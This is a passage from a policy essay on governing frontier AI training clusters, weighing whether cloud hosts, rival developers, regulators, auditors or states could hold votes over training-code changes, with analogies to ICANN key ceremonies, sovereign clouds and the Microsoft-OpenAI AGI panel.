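The host also has strong reasons not to use such a power. SpaceX would put $15 billion a year at risk by driving Anthropic away. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also took a 27% stake in OpenAI, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. If refusing an update lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would lose $1.35 billion on paper, before counting any lost business. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and may invest a further $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. Amazon also planned to put $50 billion into OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), so if a vote slowed one of the two companies, Amazon would have investments in both that company and its competitor.

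But a partner firm can also be the operator's rival. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes how a revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. Google and SpaceX rent machines to Anthropic and train competing models. Such a host might refuse an update because it was dangerous or because it would improve a rival's model, and the other members would find it hard to tell which. The host might also want the computing power for itself. Musk has said that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power became scarce.

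The host would also have to understand what it was voting on. It can see power use, network traffic and repairs, but confidential computing hides the tenant's code and data from it. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show its training code to SpaceX. Microsoft is a partial exception, because it has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so OpenAI would give away less by showing Microsoft its code.

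A developer can reduce any one host's leverage by renting from several. Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. The analyst distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is powered and online. If its main host switched off a cluster, a developer with plenty of contracts might therefore still have nowhere to move a large training run that month.

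Sastry and colleagues don't trust cloud companies to decide on access, because a profit motive would lead them to grant too much. They would have regulators set the conditions (an audit of the model, for example) and cloud companies enforce them. This arrangement suits a governed cluster too. The host could sign custody endorsements, and disconnect machines when the members voted to withdraw approval, but it would have no vote on the code. It then wouldn't need to see the developer's secrets or judge whether a competitor's model was safe.

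### Rival developers

A competitor has the expertise to judge training code and strong reason to look hard for faults. In return for a vote, it could also offer the operator a say over the competitor's own work, as Critch and Krueger's fictional institutes did for each other.

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's models, which reached the contract stage before collapsing, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). That deal was much milder than voting membership, because testing a model requires far less trust than reading the code that trains it and gives the tester no power to stop anything.

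Competition law is another obstacle. If two companies could veto each other's new products, regulators might well treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output, whatever its purpose. The companies would probably want a legal exemption or an official body to act as an intermediary. That body could use a competitor's AI model as a reviewer inside a TEE (see the discussion of code review) without giving the competitor a vote.

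### Regulators

Of the voting members, a regulator can have the most power outside the vote. If the law allows, it can demand documents, fine the company, seek a court order and ask the police to enforce it. A developer that trained a model using code the voters had refused would then be breaking the law as well as a contract.

A vote is useful even to a regulator that can already order a training run to stop. The regulator can give that order only if it knows what is happening, and the developer can keep training until the regulator finds out. Under a vote, the developer has to ask before changing the code, and if the regulator does nothing, the old code stays in place. This requirement is most useful against harms that can't be undone, such as a leak of the weights.

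Sastry and colleagues say that vote holders should have an incentive to assess a run's risk accurately. A regulator's incentives may instead bias its assessment. Officials who approve a run that causes a disaster will face an inquiry, while few people will hear about a useful model that they delayed, so they could become too cautious. They are likely to be too lenient if their government wants its own companies to win a race, since ministers may tell the regulator to approve everything quickly. Companies can also apply pressure by lobbying, offering officials jobs or threatening to build elsewhere.

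A government might use its vote for purposes unrelated to safety. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The order governed purchasing, so a company could refuse to comply and lose some sales. With a blocking vote over training code, a government could reject every update until the model's political answers suited it. A government may also be a customer with a grievance against the operator. In June 2026 Anthropic had an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Sastry and colleagues warn more generally that powerful actors, including corporations, may try to use central control over computing for their own ends.

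The law and the constitution could limit how a government member might misuse its vote. A statute might let the regulator refuse a proposal only on listed grounds, such as the removal of a safety test or a new route for copying the weights, and require it to give reasons that a court could review. The constitution could let a government member vote on proposals but not make them, so that it could not directly order a particular kind of training. The member could still steer the developer by refusing every proposal except the kind it wanted, which is a reason to let the other members outvote it.

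If the developer bypasses the regulator, the regulator can go to court. But if the government backs the developer, it will probably tell the regulator not to sue.

### Auditors

An auditor is likely to be the best-informed outside member, since its job is to read code and test models. But the developer may pay its fees and decide what it can see.

Financial auditing shows the risk of auditors depending on the companies they check for income. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. American law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and has a committee of independent directors hire them instead of the managers.

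The best evidence on auditors' fees comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment there by Esther Duflo and three other economists, auditors in the treatment group received a fixed fee from a central pool, went to factories chosen at random and knew that a second team would recheck some of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The economists made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way the auditors were paid.

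Developers could pay into a similar pool, perhaps in proportion to their computing power, and a public body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can review a frontier training run, their staff often know people at the developers, and each new auditor would need months to learn the code. The rechecks would be easier to copy, since a second auditor could examine a few approved updates each month without telling the first which ones.

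The voting rules may not protect an auditor's access. A developer would need other members' votes to remove an auditor from the constitution, but it could leave the auditor's vote in place and cancel its building passes, answer its questions late or stop paying it. The auditor would then have to choose between voting without the information it needs and rejecting every proposal. The constitution could stop the review clock whenever the auditor certified that it lacked access, as with source code that arrives late.

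An auditor can stop a version of the code only if the rules require its consent, as they did for 9c3e. If the other members can outvote it, it can still resign and publicly explain why, provided its contract allows this without the developer's approval. An auditor with many clients can afford to resign, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer may persuade itself that staying is more useful.

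### States as approvers of one another's training

Unlike the other arrangements, a vote among states is balanced, because each state's companies need the other states' consent. But a state that voted on individual updates to a rival's code would learn the rival's methods, which neither side would accept. States are more likely to agree on common rules, or on the launcher alone, and leave the training code to someone both sides trust.

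Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two such states would keep their agreement. Staying in it is worth 1 to each side. Breaking it starts a race in which winning is worth U, while losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first to cheat would otherwise win, cheating is worth

U × (1 − p) × w,

and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the state that cheats first needs a w above 0.74 for cheating to pay. If winning is worth 2, a w of 0.56 is enough. (Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable whatever the value of w if p is greater than 1/U, but their formula gives 1 − 1/U, or one third when U is 1.5.)

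Aarne and Petrie think verification, in which states check one another's training but cannot block it, would probably be more stable than a binding vote. A state that catches another cheating under verification can start racing immediately, which keeps w close to one half. Under binding rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. If that raised w to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08 in the model and the agreement would fail. They see an exception if breaking the rules for even a few hours could bring a decisive advantage.

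These numbers depend on guesses. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe that destroys both sides, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. A government that would much rather lose to its rival than be destroyed would be more tempted to cheat than the formula implies.

Physical control is also unequal. A state can seize a cluster on its own territory, while other states can only withhold keys or licences they hold elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions neutral data centres built and guarded jointly by the parties, which would remove most of the host state's advantage. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be strong. They also propose that smaller states share one approver's position, which would give them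 a reason to join without adding dozens of vetoes.

### Outsiders with a hold over one owner's system

The internet's root key ceremonies closely resemble the proposed arrangement in form. The domain name system translates names such as un.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. All of these signatures depend on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps this key in tamper-resistant hardware at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year it holds a ceremony at which the hardware signs the working keys for the next few months.

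ICANN's staff can't normally activate the hardware alone. At each site, seven volunteers from the internet community, who don't work for ICANN, hold keys to safe-deposit boxes containing smart cards. Activating the hardware requires cards from three of them. Another seven people hold shares of a key to the backup, and any five of them together can restore the backup. ICANN follows a published script, streams the ceremony and invites auditors.

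The volunteers are more like witnesses than voters. They don't decide what the root contains, and ICANN chooses them, owns the buildings and opens the safes. They could in principle refuse to attend. But the signatures would eventually expire, and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine addresses worldwide, so nobody would refuse over an ordinary disagreement. Stopping a training run for a week would do much less harm to the public, so a threat to refuse would be more credible there.

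In April 2020 the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so several of them sent their safe-deposit keys to ICANN, whose staff held the ceremony while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three. This was a sensible decision in an emergency, and it was carried out openly, but it gave the operator control of outsiders' credentials. Members of a training cluster could avoid this by keeping their signing keys at home and voting remotely, as CCF already allows.

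European sovereign clouds divide control of commercial systems. In 2015 Microsoft announced a German cloud with T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, as "data trustee". Microsoft's engineers could reach customer data only with permission from T-Systems or the customer. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, which T-Systems had no power to prevent.

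Later versions differ in what the local partner controls. T-Systems has also worked with Google on a cloud where T-Systems manages the encryption keys outside Google's systems, so Google's software needs a key from T-Systems to decrypt stored data. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology and tests Google's software updates before installing them. This is the nearest commercial parallel to a vote on code, because the partner can decline an update from a much larger supplier. However, if it kept declining updates, it would be running old software with known flaws.

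Microsoft's 2025 plan for its European cloud has its own employees in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere. That June, the legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Local staff are a weak check on pressure from the parent company's government because they still work for the parent.

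In all these sovereign clouds, customers wanted control divided between the provider and a partner, and they paid for it. The partner keeps the provider from accessing the customers' data. No known sovereign cloud lets a partner stop the provider from training its own model on its own machines.

### The expert panel that lasted six months

Microsoft and OpenAI once let outsiders decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a decision worth billions of dollars. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The companies' partnership had long included terms that would change when OpenAI achieved AGI, and originally OpenAI alone could declare that it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause back to 2019 and mentions a report that a later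 contract tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape its obligations. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged.

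OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement again two months later. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft conclude that the AGI clause is gone, which would leave the panel with nothing to decide. There is no known record of the panel ever making a ruling.

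The panel's job was to settle a question of fact so that neither company could settle it in its own favour, and it could never have stopped a training run. The episode is still a warning for voting members, because the two companies created the panel by contract and could remove its purpose the same way, without asking the experts or the public. To avoid this, outside members of a training cluster would need to be parties to the agreement or have their position protected by law.

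### What could make a developer accept votes

Contracts can already limit training. Under Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so they may never have constrained anything. Still, Microsoft accepted a ceiling on its own training in return for access to OpenAI's technology. An investor, insurer or large customer might obtain a vote in the same way. But the parties could later renegotiate the contract, and the developer would have the most leverage when its investors were most eager for the next model.

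Company law probably wouldn't prevent an AI company from giving outsiders votes over its cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A listed company would still have to warn investors that outsiders could halt its main project.

A government could require a developer to accept outside votes on its cluster as a condition of something the developer needs, such as a data centre permit or an export licence for chips. The United States already attaches conditions to some chip exports, so it could require outside votes on an American company's cluster abroad, but it couldn't use export licences to require them for a cluster in Texas.

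No known law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom gives an outside body a vote on the machines or code of a training cluster. The EU's AI Act comes closest. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, a threshold, initially 10²⁵ training operations. From August 2026, the Commission can evaluate such models, demand changes, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers mostly concern models on the European market. The Commission could make a forbidden run much less profitable, but it couldn't block an update to the training code before the developer ran it.

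American federal rules have been weaker and less stable. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In early June 2026, Axios reported that Trump had not issued an order that could require companies to share new models with regulators before release. Even such an order would apply after training. A 2025 California law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission to train. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and no known statute lets it compel them to cooperate.

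A legislature could give the members their power directly. It would have to name the members or the body that appoints them, say what they may refuse and on what grounds, and make it an offence to train a model above a certain size outside the governed cluster. A treaty binds only states, so it would need similar national laws to bind companies. If a government can use emergency powers to order a company to carry out work for national defence, it may also be able to order the company to ignore the members, so the law would have to say whether such an order overrides their votes.

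### Inspection, reporting and licensing

Legislators who could pass such a law might prefer inspection, which is simpler and the most readily available alternative. Inspectors can examine a data centre with today's hardware, need no gated secret, and don't slow the developer's repairs. They may also notice things that nobody thought to put in a constitution. But they find a violation only after it has begun, so inspection works better against a slow accumulation of forbidden training than against a single change that could leak the weights.

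Reporting is even less burdensome. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power confirms the notification before granting access. Airlines already make similar checks on passenger lists, and banks on customers' identities. The board considers the approach technically feasible.

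Having compute suppliers report training runs to the government would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their machines, much better than Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which would be checking themselves because the supplier and the developer belong to the same group. A developer might also rent machines in a country outside the system. The government would learn from a report that a run is starting, but not about later changes, such as someone dropping the nightly safety test in week six.

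Licensing adds the power to refuse. A regulator approves the developer, or each large training run, and can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks its conditions. It makes a few decisions a year, with time to hear from experts, and anyone it turns down can appeal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing among its proposals for making it possible to halt dangerous training worldwide. The paper notes that a limit based on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power, and proposes that expert panels revise it regularly. Licensing also leaves the decision with one government, which a vote among several kinds of member is supposed to avoid.

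Al Ramiah and colleagues separate setting the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and compare the three to a tax code, the tax an employer withholds from wages and a later audit. A vote mostly adds enforcement. Somebody still has to set the rules by deciding what counts as dangerous, and verify compliance by checking for undeclared machines.

The hardware for withholding is also the most disputed part. The experts the UN board consulted disagreed about whether hardware could verify AI development between rival states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. A domestic regulator dealing with a company that rents its machines has an easier task. It could begin with a licence that required inspection and immediate reports of code changes. Once someone had shown that a large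 training run could work with its checkpoint key under a vote, the regulator could require the developer to adopt that arrangement.
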